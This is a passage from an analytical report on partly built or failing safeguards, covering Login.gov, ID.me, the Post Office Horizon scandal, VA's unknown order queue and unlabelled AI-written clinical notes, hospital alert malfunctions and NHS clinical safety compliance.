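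Ochoa's testimony shows that agencies relied on a check that was missing, but not how many impostors got through as a result. There is better evidence that agencies cared whether Login.gov met the standard. Of 21 large agencies that used it, 12 told GAO that its failure to meet the standard was a problem for them, and the Small Business Administration paused its plans to use the service after the inspector general's findings. Agencies also need to know what each service does to divide work between them, as the Treasury did when it used Login.gov for about ten applications that needed only the lowest level of assurance and ID.me for about 15 that needed IAL2.

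GSA agreed with the findings. MeriTalk's *GSA Officials Misled Federal Agencies on Login.gov Compliance* reports that the commissioner responsible, Sonny Hashmi, called the misstatements "completely unacceptable" but pointed out that GSA had discovered them and referred them to the inspector general. Ochoa confirmed that her investigation began with a notification from GSA's general counsel in April 2022. GSA deserves credit for the referral, though according to GAO, officials had known since 2020 that IAL2 was not available. Ochoa blamed a culture in which staff saw oversight as a burden. One person who worked on Login.gov told her office that "no one was at the wheel" for decisions about IAL2.

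After the inspector general's report in March 2023, GSA changed its websites to offer only the lower level. In early 2024 it tested letting everyone choose a post office from the start, an option it had previously kept for people who could not upload their identity document. Of those who verified successfully in the pilot, 57% had chosen this alternative to facial recognition at the outset. Certification came only in October 2024, six years after the first of the agreements, when *General Services Administration's announces certification of Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2) compliance* (2024) announced that an independent assessor had certified both the post office route and a new selfie check. GSA still offers the older, uncertified service alongside them, so agencies need to know which one they are buying.

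### ID.me

Unlike Login.gov, ID.me had a human check, but it had too few staff to carry it out. States relied on those staff to interview by video the 10 to 15% of users whom the software could not verify. In April 2021, the average wait exceeded four hours in 14 of 21 state programmes.

That same month, ID.me's leaders met officials from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which was considering using the company for a programme of payments to parents. According to minutes obtained by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and the Committee on Oversight and Reform, the company told the officials that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". The two figures are not directly comparable, because waits can be short on one day and long over the month. But California, Texas and Florida were among the 14 states with waits above four hours, so the average for all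 users that month is unlikely to have been close to two hours. The IRS would have needed a realistic figure to judge how many parents it could safely send to ID.me.

The IRS then used ID.me for the payments. The committees did not show that the correct figure would have changed its decision. The effect on people claiming unemployment benefits was more direct, because they could not get their money until someone took their call. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021, and 23% had no desktop or laptop computer. Waiting four hours for a video call is hard when using a shared family phone, and even harder at a public library.

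ID.me also exaggerated the fraud that its checks were meant to prevent. In June 2021 its chief executive said that fraud had cost the unemployment programmes more than $400 billion. The company could not show the committees how it had reached that figure, which was nearly ten times the $45.7 billion in potential fraud that the Labor Department's inspector general had identified. One of the estimates it cited in support, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, was partly based on ID.me's own claim. An inflated estimate of fraud can make long queues and wrongful refusals seem acceptable.

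The company told reporters that it regretted the waits, which it described as "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud". Fraud could plausibly have lengthened the queue, since fraudsters who failed the face match would have joined the same line as genuine claimants, but it does not explain the figure that ID.me gave the IRS. Insurance Journal reported that former employees were among those who had complained that the company was unprepared for the number of applications. It also reported that the committees were led by Democrats and were still investigating the accuracy of the facial recognition. Without that information, nobody can say how many of the 10 to 15% were genuine claimants whom the software had failed.

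ID.me said it had since hired more staff to deal with the waits. The published averages cover only April 2021, so they don't show how quickly the queues shrank. After a public outcry over privacy, the IRS had announced that it would move away from outside facial recognition services. However, CyberScoop's *ID.me misled IRS on processing times for identity verification, congressional investigators found* reported in November 2022 that the agency was still using ID.me.

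### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon did by far the most harm of the four. The Post Office introduced it from late 1999 to keep its branches' accounts, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster in charge of a branch counted the cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. If the count fell short, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference, at once or in instalments. The Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters over missing money.

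A prosecutor who treated a shortfall as proof of dishonesty had to assume that Horizon's figures were right and that nobody outside the branch could have altered them unnoticed. The High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) examined both assumptions in a civil case brought by subpostmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published the judgment among its evidence. Mr Justice Fraser's findings show how much Horizon's records could have proved, though he did not rule on any conviction or on what caused any particular shortfall.

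Horizon's figures were often wrong. The Post Office's own expert witness, Dr Worden, accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts, and the judge, Fraser, found more. Some bugs went undiscovered for years, but Fujitsu knew about others. One of its employees wrote in February 2006 that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to its bugs. Fraser concluded that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that its successor did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it.

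The second assumption was wrong too. Fujitsu's support staff needed remote access to do their work, and some of them could insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Transactions they inserted could look like the subpostmaster's own. For many years, everyone in a large support team had an especially powerful form of access that let them do more or less what they wanted, although Fujitsu's internal documents stated that they should not have it.

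An audit log of what privileged users did would have been an effective safeguard, but Fujitsu built it in pieces. There was no log of these users before 2009, and from 2009 until July 2015 the log recorded only when they logged on and off. The experts on both sides agreed that even the later entries were of little use as evidence of remote access. Fujitsu also kept forms documenting some changes, but staff completed a fair number of them afterwards, and the person who requested a change was often the one who monitored it. The available records showed that staff used the powerful access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, which Dr Worden put at about once every working day, but nobody could establish what they had done each time.

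For most of Horizon's life, neither the Post Office nor a subpostmaster could use the log to show whether somebody at Fujitsu had changed a branch's figures. In principle, that uncertainty made it harder for a subpostmaster to prove interference, but a criminal court is supposed to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A court could not do so on this point if it was unaware that Fujitsu had remote access.

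Fujitsu kept a secure, read-only store of Horizon data that included every key pressed at branch counters. The Post Office did not consult this store in full before deciding how to deal with a discrepancy. It relied instead on more convenient management data, chiefly from a system called Credence, which did not capture every keystroke.

In 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a phone bill of £76.09, and Credence showed that the subpostmaster had then reversed the payment. The Post Office charged him for the missing sum. He paid, but he denied having reversed anything and, worried about his reputation, brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was telling the truth. If he had paid without challenging the charge, the mistake would probably never have been discovered.

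The Post Office gave practical reasons for not using the audit store. It made more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts a year. Only Fujitsu could retrieve the data, and retrieval was slow and cost hundreds of pounds per request above an annual allowance. The subpostmasters' own expert agreed that checking the store before every correction would be impractical. Fraser accepted this too, but he saw no good reason not to check the data in a serious dispute, especially a criminal case.

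Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and had no access to the systems behind them. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, which its chief architect told the court was deliberate. A subpostmaster who disagreed had to ring a helpline, and Horizon kept no record of the dispute. A branch could not open for the next trading period until its accounts were complete, so subpostmasters signed off figures they believed were wrong. Anyone who read the accounts later would see only that the subpostmaster had accepted them.

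Dr Worden listed 18 "countermeasures" that he believed made Horizon robust, including subpostmasters' checks on their own accounts, testing, and the correction of bugs after someone had reported them. The judge, Fraser, rejected much of the list because several items were ordinary good practice or depended on people outside the system noticing a fault. He observed that, by the same reasoning, the lawsuit itself would count as a countermeasure. Dr Worden had also cited the Post Office's handling of disputed corrections involving one bank, Santander, as a sign that the process worked well. Fraser read the same figures as showing that about one in four of those corrections had been wrong.

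According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that the Post Office held some people liable for small sums, while others went to prison. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, the inquiry's chair, Williams, attributed the harm to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's dependability.

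For years the Post Office replied to critics with denials, a stance Fraser compared to insisting that the earth is flat. After a BBC programme in August 2015, it said there was no evidence that computer faults had caused the losses at the branches in question. In July 2016 its chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on one critic's account of a bug, and a senior colleague called off the work the same day. That month the board approved a strategy that described the organisation's IT as "not fit for purpose", while the Post Office's solicitors were telling the subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls.

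The Post Office's position has since changed completely. In 2025 its chair, Nigel Railton, said that it "did not listen to postmasters" and had let them down. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, he said that more than £1.2 billion in redress had been paid so far, to 9,100 people. The inquiry had yet to publish the rest of its findings in July 2026, when Williams (2026) reported on his work in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*.

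Fujitsu seems to have corrected the weaknesses in its logs and access controls in about 2017, when a new version of Horizon came in. Experts for both sides considered that version relatively robust. Fraser warned the Post Office against using its reliability to defend the older versions, since part of the improvement came from fixing bugs found in live use.

### What the four cases share

In each case the operator could not deliver everything set out in a written procedure, and outsiders had little way of finding out. The IRS, the subpostmasters and GSA's customers all had to rely on what others told them. CMS knew that its system was unfinished, but its data was too poor to show how many people were affected.

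The harm fell on different people largely because the operators had different rules for unresolved cases. An applicant with an unresolved inconsistency on HealthCare.gov stayed insured, while a claimant in ID.me's queue went without money and a subpostmaster with a disputed shortfall had to pay. An agency that cannot finish a safeguard in time can still decide what happens to people while they wait. Leniency also carries risks, since HealthCare.gov may have subsidised people who did not qualify, and Login.gov's missing check made things easier for impostors. But an overpayment is easier to correct than a prison sentence, because the agency can often recover the money later.

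The evidence varies in strength. Lawyers and experts for both sides tested the Horizon findings in court. The inspectors general had access to their agencies' staff and data, and the agencies accepted their conclusions. The ID.me findings come from the company's critics, though they are based on the company's own figures. Bad records also limit what investigators can find, so a system with worse logs may get a milder report. The HealthCare.gov inspectors could not count the people affected, and the Horizon judge could not count the alterations to branch accounts.

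Inquiries cannot give a failure rate, so registers and surveys of the AI that US agencies use today are a better guide to how common gaps in safeguards are. Inquiries also cannot show what would have happened without the safeguard. If ID.me had never offered video calls, some claimants might have got their money faster through another route, and others might have got nothing.

The effects of an unfinished safeguard are also hard to separate from those of the organisation's other failings. A complete log of Fujitsu's remote access would have given subpostmasters a much better chance of defending themselves, if someone had disclosed it to them. But it might have made little difference to the Post Office's own decisions, because the Post Office seldom looked at the excellent record it already had of what happened at its counters.

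## Incident reviews in hospitals: lost orders and untraceable AI notes

When a safeguard fails in a hospital, reviewers can often use patients' charts to judge what happened to each of them. How well this works depends on the records, as two reviews at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, show. In 2020 and 2021, a record system without AI misdirected thousands of medical orders, but it kept a list of them, so staff could eventually check whether patients had been harmed. VA clinicians now also use AI chat tools to write notes, and the department cannot tell afterwards which notes were written with them.

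### The unknown queue

VA first used its new electronic health record on October 24, 2020, at the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington. The software came from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. Clinicians use it to order things like X-rays, blood tests and follow-up appointments. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a review by the department's Office of Inspector General, explains how orders went missing:

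1. A clinician entered an order and chose a location for it from a drop-down list.
2. Cerner had matched each type of order to the locations that could receive it, but the list also included locations that did not match.
3. If the clinician chose one of these, the system accepted the order as though nothing was wrong.
4. The system could not deliver the order, so it put it in a list called the "unknown queue". The clinic or laboratory received nothing, and the clinician got no warning.

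The queue was a safeguard meant to catch undeliverable orders so that somebody could correct them, but it only worked if somebody checked it. Clinicians at Mann-Grandstaff did not know it existed, and staff there could not open it. A VA briefing compared the system to a post office that stuffs undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it. Once staff learned of the queue, they relied on a Cerner employee to send them a daily list, then cancelled and re-entered each order by hand.

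Patients noticed the problem first, when some asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner, and by the next day Cerner's service desk had found more than 2,000. These dated from the move to the new system, when staff had to re-enter old radiology orders by hand. Between the launch and June 2021, the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services, such as cardiology and physical therapy.

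The VA's old record system handled the same mistake better. It warned clinicians that an order was invalid and would not let them sign it, so they knew to try again. Patients would have been safer if the new system had also rejected such orders.

### Harm to patients

In June 2021 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), VA's health service, began to check whether the lost orders had harmed anyone. Its reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events.

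| Severity | Adverse events | VHA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Permanent loss of some bodily function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care |
| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care |

One of the two patients who suffered major harm was a homeless veteran with a history of depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line from a park and described a plan for suicide. Emergency services responded, and the veteran was hospitalized. The appointment would have given a psychiatrist a chance to intervene two weeks earlier,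 though it might not have prevented the crisis.

Even the "minor" cases could involve long delays. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about managing it because the first order had gone to the queue. By the time a doctor ordered the appointment again, the patient had also been diagnosed with kidney disease caused by diabetes. VA OIG did not say that the delay caused the kidney disease.

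Reviewers found an adverse event in about 12% of their assessments. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all 11,000 orders, because VA OIG does not describe the 1,286 as a random sample, and a late X-ray may carry a different risk from a missed psychiatric appointment. VA OIG also relied on VHA's data without checking it independently. Still, this is much better evidence of harm than the e-government inquiries could offer, because clinicians looked at individual patients and judged how the delay had affected them.

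The first two rounds of the review took about 456 hours, and a manager at Mann-Grandstaff estimated that staff there spent another 597 hours reviewing the orders and acting on them. That work took time away from other patients.

### Who should have watched the queue?

Cerner had known about the queue for years. One of its leaders told the inspectors that all its clients have an unknown queue that "they monitor and work through", and customers had described problems with it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014. But the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner gave VA usable information about the queue before the launch. A Cerner vice president knew of no such warning, and another leader confirmed that the company did not bring up the queue for a few months.

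After seeing a draft of the inspectors' findings, Cerner supplied a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and their supervisor told the inspectors they had not known about it before the launch. Cerner said an email recorded the approval, but VA's modernisation office could not produce the email.

VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations but disputed much of their account. He described the queue as an ordinary failsafe that VA and Cerner had discussed at a workshop in 2020, and blamed both organisations for not monitoring it. He also argued that the radiology orders should not count as unfilled, because they came from walk-in patients and clinicians had entered them by mistake. VA OIG counted them because radiology staff had to deal with each one. Remy agreed that the other 2,512 orders had gone unfilled.

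Clinicians chose the wrong locations, but the software offered them those locations and then accepted the orders, so even a careful clinician had little reason to suspect a mistake. Human error, which Remy gave as the usual reason orders go unfilled, was therefore only part of the cause.

His best argument was that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest wanted to keep the queue because, now that they knew how to use it, they thought it made veterans safer. The queue did catch the orders, but VA had lacked the rest of the safeguard, which took well over a year to add. In September 2021 Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the list. In February 2022 it added a warning for clinicians, and from March VHA staff could produce a list of the lost orders themselves.

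Even then, VA and the inspectors disagreed about whether the repairs had worked. On June 23, 2022, the head of VA's modernisation office told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning the inspectors had found 522. Both figures may be right, because the average in Remy's letter was for Mann-Grandstaff alone and the 522 orders came from six medical centres. The first hospital had largely dealt with its queue while orders were building up at others.

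Two months earlier, the same official had told Congress there was no evidence the system had harmed any patients. VHA staff had sent that official details of patient harm in December 2021. VA later paused most of the rollout for years to fix the software and resumed it in 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*).

### AI notes without labels

VA staff may use two general-purpose AI chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in material such as a visit transcript, add a prompt, and copy the result into the patient's record. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) warned that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA OIG published its full findings in *Review of Generative Artificial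 Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026).

VA cannot measure how much its clinicians use the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at an app that two employees had built for colleagues to share prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical (56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes). The prompts show that staff were using general-purpose tools to write medical notes, and nobody was centrally checking the prompts or what they produced. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the clinical share of all use may differ from the 59% found in the app.

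The prompt affects how many mistakes the AI makes. VA OIG cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues that tested AI on clinical documentation and found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, meaning content that the AI had made up, and an omission rate of 3.5%. The researchers considered 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That works out to about 0.7% for major hallucinations and 0.6% for major omissions. VA's rates could be higher or lower, since they depend on the model and the prompt. Omissions may be harder to catch than hallucinations, because a clinician who rereads the note has to remember what is missing.

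VHA relies partly on the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, where staff report medical errors and near misses, to catch such mistakes. The system is well established, but it had no category for AI as a cause, and VA had no way to identify AI-written text in patients' records. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for an AI category in 2025, but VHA shares the system with the Defense Health Agency, its military counterpart, and the two had not reached a formal decision.

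With the unknown queue, staff could work through a list of lost orders and contact the patients. If VA learned that a popular AI prompt tends to leave out drug allergies, staff would have no such list of affected notes. Adding labels now would not identify the notes that clinicians had already written.

### A search that found nothing

The reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

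That could mean the chat tools had caused no harm, or that nobody had connected the harm to AI. For a report to mention AI, somebody has to notice an error, report it, know that AI helped write the note, and think this is worth mentioning. The person who reports the error may not have written the note. The patient safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a report might be filed under what happened to the patient, without identifying AI's role.

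Some invented figures show how little the search can reveal. Suppose AI-written notes lead to 200 harmful errors in a year, and staff report one in ten of them. That makes 20 reports. If one in ten of the people reporting knows that AI was involved, and half of those mention it, the expected number of reports that mention AI is

200 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1

The chance of finding none is then about 37%. If only one in 100 knows that AI was involved, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of finding none rises to about 90%, so a search would probably find nothing whether there had been 200 harmful errors or none. But if every AI-written note had a label and everyone who reported an error mentioned the label, there would be about 20 reports to find, and finding none would be good evidence that there had been far fewer errors.

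VA OIG did not show that the chat tools had harmed anyone. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies and internal documents, but they did not set out to compare AI-written notes with what happened during visits. They established that VA could not readily detect a pattern of harm, which is a weaker claim than the one about the unknown queue.

### Similar notes under different rules

VA is more cautious with another of its AI tools, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts a note for the medical record. VA classed it as high-impact, so it had to follow the federal minimum practices, such as testing before use. VA did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so these requirements did not apply to them, even though most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for similar work.

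The difference seems to arise because VA classified the tools by what they were built for. The scribe is a clinical product, while a chat tool can also write emails and summarise meetings. A VA AI leader told the inspectors that the chat tools are "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". But leaving an allergy out of a patient's note is equally dangerous whichever tool wrote it. VA could have kept the chat tools in the ordinary category for office work and applied stricter rules when clinicians used them for notes.

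VA labeled 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. The omission of the chat tools therefore looks more like a gap in the classification than part of a general attempt to avoid the rules. The contrast with the scribe also does not prove that the scribe's notes are more accurate, because VA OIG's review concentrated on the chat tools and described the scribe's safeguards mainly for comparison.

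### The case for fast access

VA leaders had reasons for making the chat tools widely available with light oversight. VA's AI strategy (2025) estimated that a pilot of VA GPT saved each user about 10 hours a month, at a cost of $1.25. The strategy called for rapidly expanding access to general-purpose tools, but for piloting the scribe first and expanding it only if the pilot succeeded. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care* reports that some employees saved up to six hours a week with general-purpose AI. VA's acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, argued that "there is risk of not deploying technology". She is right that delay has a downside, because doctors who spend less time on paperwork can spend more time with patients.

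Leaders also told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That was consistent with the 2025 memorandum on AI in which the White House told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation. After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make care decisions.

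VA also had general rules that covered the tools. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities* reports that Charles Worthington, then VA's technology chief, told a congressional hearing that AI systems go through the same authorisation as any other system before they receive veterans' data. The security and privacy rules he described can help keep a patient's data from leaking, but they include no test of whether a note is accurate.

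VA OIG rejected the comparison with search engines. A search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that a clinician can put straight into a medical record. The inspectors added that the same White House memorandum requires agencies to manage risks in proportion to how serious they are. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reported that the push to reduce oversight may have introduced new vulnerabilities.

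The leaders' argument is strongest for ordinary office work, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. For clinical notes, its strength depends on how carefully clinicians check what the AI has written. Clinicians who compare every sentence with the transcript will miss fewer errors than those who skim the note, but they will also save less time. The estimates of time saved do not show how carefully clinicians checked the notes.

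VA could have added some of the missing safeguards without delaying access for long. It could have asked clinicians to add a line to each note saying that they had used AI. Clinicians could easily forget to add the line by hand, so the records would still have been incomplete, but they would have been more useful. VA could also have involved the patient safety centre from the start. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that it should have been involved "even for awareness", but had had only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health.

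The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other documents. They used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and checked the output against the originals. Their process suggests that a general-purpose tool can be used with more checks than VA had required of its clinicians, although the inspectors' work was not clinical.

### Promised repairs

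VA began making changes before the full review came out. After the January warning, it added a patient safety representative to a group that assesses AI in its health service. The National Center for Patient Safety planned to add an AI category to a future version of the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise errors involving AI.

The head of VHA, John Bartrum, agreed in principle to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed. He fully accepted the other two recommendations, which were to consider giving the chat tools the same safeguards as the scribe, and to include AI risks in existing patient safety programmes. The plan includes testing before use, continued monitoring and penalties for misuse. VA set a target of April 2027 for all three recommendations.

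As of July 9, 2026, VA OIG's web page for *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* still listed all three recommendations as open. The review had been out for less than a month, so this does not suggest that VA was delaying. Bartrum resigned that month, and FedScoop reported that John Figueroa had taken over as acting head. A new leader may still carry out the plan, but Bartrum, who signed it, is no longer there to answer for it.

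The scribe is moving beyond its pilot, which began at 10 medical centres in October 2025. ExecutiveBiz reports that early results from Rise8, a contractor hired to expand the scribe, showed strong approval from clinicians and veterans and less paperwork. These results measure satisfaction and workload, which can improve even if some notes contain serious errors. Robles (September 2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that VA would expand the tool gradually. Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that Abridge had won a place on a contract to supply such technology for both VA's old and new record systems.

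A gradual expansion gives VA time to find problems while fewer patients are exposed to them. But if the scribe's notes are later hard to distinguish from other notes, their errors could be as hard to trace as those from the chat tools, at a much larger scale. VA would benefit from deciding how to label AI-written notes before it expands the scribe much further.

### Alerts that stopped working

Hospitals had trouble noticing silent failures long before they used AI chat tools. Many record systems include clinical alerts, which remind a doctor to order a test or warn that a drug may be unsafe. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines alerts that did not work as intended. These alerts followed rules that people had written and did not use generative AI. Unlike the partly built safeguards at VA, they were complete and malfunctioned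 later, but the hospital had no reliable way to notice.

The researchers found four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One affected a reminder to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. Somebody had changed the drug's internal code in another part of the system, but the alert still checked for the old code, so it stopped appearing for patients who had newly started the drug. It could still appear for patients with the old code, so a doctor might have seen it for some patients and assumed that it worked for all.

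Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* describes the other three. A reminder to screen children for lead stopped working after somebody accidentally edited its rule. A software upgrade set off many unnecessary alerts. A fault in an outside drug database caused an alert to recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one.

The researchers discovered the amiodarone fault by chance, during a demonstration of the software. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*, they then reviewed the activity of all 201 alerts and found the other three. They could do this because the hospital had recorded when its alerts appeared. VA had no comparable record of AI-written notes to search for unusual patterns.

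Wright and colleagues concluded that alerts that fail to appear are especially hard to detect. Doctors will probably complain if they see too many alerts, but they have no particular reason to notice a missing one. In the researchers' survey of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software, 93% said their organisation had experienced such a malfunction. These answers are self-reported and cover both minor and serious faults, so they do not show how many patients were harmed.

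*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine similar malfunctions at a range of healthcare organisations. They involved the way a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops. Some alerts appeared when they should not have, and others failed to appear when needed. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such malfunctions occur.

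In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, concentrating on those that staff dismissed. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals over six months in 2023. One alert prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment, but they took no action on 98% of the roughly 141,000 times it appeared. A panel of experts blamed its design, because a past diagnosis such as depression could trigger it even if the patient was in hospital for something else.

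In the earlier harm formula, an alert like this has high coverage but may have low effectiveness, because staff see it constantly and rarely act on it. Some of the alerts were unnecessary, so a dismissal does not always mean that a nurse ignored a risk. The Mayo Clinic's method helps find alerts that appear too often, but it started with the most frequently dismissed ones, so it could easily miss alerts that had stopped appearing. A hospital can find those by entering orders for simulated patients and checking whether the expected warnings appear.

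## Registers and surveys of deployed systems

Researchers have counted how many digital tools in England's National Health Service (NHS), with or without AI, have the safety documents that the law requires, and US agencies publish inventories of their own AI. In both the NHS count and the US inventories, more than four in five of the systems that needed full safety documentation lacked at least part of it. Neither source measures how many of those systems were unsafe.

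### Two safety standards in the NHS

In England, a digital tool that influences patients' care has to meet two legally binding safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which must identify the tool's risks and reduce them. DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses the tool, and covers the risks of using it there. A well-designed prescribing tool might still be dangerous, for instance, in a hospital that has linked it to an out-of-date list of allergies. For each standard, a clinician trained as a clinical safety officer assesses the risks and sets out the evidence in a safety report. A manufacturer can give the same report to every customer, but each organisation that uses the tool has to write its own.

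No national body monitors whether digital health technology complies with clinical safety standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in February and March 2025. These were all the NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services, and all the integrated care boards, which plan local care. Public bodies have a legal duty to answer such requests, so the results depend less on who chooses to reply than in an ordinary survey. By June, 204 organisations (85.4%) had responded. Some had first claimed a legal exemption and gave figures only after a challenge.

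Of the organisations that responded, 178 could say how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product that ten hospitals use counts as ten deployments because each hospital must do its own assessment. Among the deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had reports for both standards, 13.3% had a report for only one, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Thirteen organisations reported that all their tools had both reports, and 16 reported that none did.

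The typical organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its tools, somewhat higher than the overall figure. This suggests organisations with many tools had documented a smaller share of them.

These percentages are imprecise. Only 147 organisations, with 9,292 deployments between them, gave enough detail to calculate their rate of full assurance. The study's figure of more than 10,000 tools without documented assurance seems to come from applying the 70.1% to all 14,747. Organisations also appear to have counted tools differently, since three trusts reported using only three each while another reported 1,115. The missing answers could make the results too favourable, because some organisations said they did not hold the information, and an organisation without a list of its tools has probably not assessed them all. Still, correcting for these problems would probably not bring the 17% close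 to full compliance.

### What missing paperwork means

A missing report does not prove that a tool is dangerous, because a hospital may have tested the tool carefully and never written down the results, or lost the report. The study did not measure harm, but it gave examples of what can go wrong. After a coding error in QRISK2, a calculator for heart disease risk, clinicians had to review patients who had received wrong scores over seven years. That error is a reason to assess such tools, but it does not show that a missing report was the cause.

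Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, objected to the alarm that followed the study. Pavard, who works for a consultancy that helps organisations meet the standards, agreed that the NHS applies them unevenly. But Pavard argued that staff have used many older systems for years and may already know their risks, so writing a safety report now might add little. Some manufacturers may have reports that hospitals never requested or did not keep. Some organisations also apply the standards to every digital tool, however low its risk, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

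The point about older systems is reasonable, but the Boston hospital had used its alerts for years when its thyroid-test reminder stopped appearing, and staff still did not notice. Many manufacturers' reports could be missing because hospitals never requested them, but that doesn't explain a hospital's failure to write its own. A hospital that never asked for the manufacturer's report also doesn't know which risks the manufacturer left for it to manage.

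Pavard's strongest argument is that clinicians who move to paperwork spend less time with patients. Many hospitals use the same products, and their safety officers repeatedly write similar assessments of them. Pavard knew of no published evidence that hiring more safety officers improves patients' outcomes.

In August 2026, BMJ Group reported on a second analysis of the survey, *Unfit for the future?*, in which the researchers looked for causes using unpublished staffing figures and the comments organisations had added to their replies. The organisations had an average of one full-time safety officer each, or 1.3 at NHS trusts. Trusts averaged 107 tools in the original study, which works out at roughly 80 per full-time officer, though the trusts that answered the two questions were not exactly the same. That ratio probably overstates the time available, because most officers did the work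 alongside another job. Eleven organisations had given the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who would have had little time for it.

The researchers identified four causes that made each other worse:

- poor understanding of the standards
- weak governance, such as having no central list of tools
- ineffective processes for checking them
- treating the safety officer's work as an extra duty and not as a job

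Some organisations had refused the original request on grounds meant for crime prevention or for health and safety, which suggests they did not know what clinical safety meant. These explanations come from short written comments, and the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. Still, they fit the pattern of a partly built safeguard, where the law requires an assessment but nobody at the organisation has time to do it.

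The researchers and their critic agree more about the remedy than about the headline figure. The researchers proposed assessing products centrally and leaving each organisation to assess only its local risks. They also proposed enforcement by the health regulator. Pavard also wanted organisations to share assessments. If one team assessed a widely used product for the whole country, the existing safety officers could cover far more tools.

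### The US deadline of April 2026

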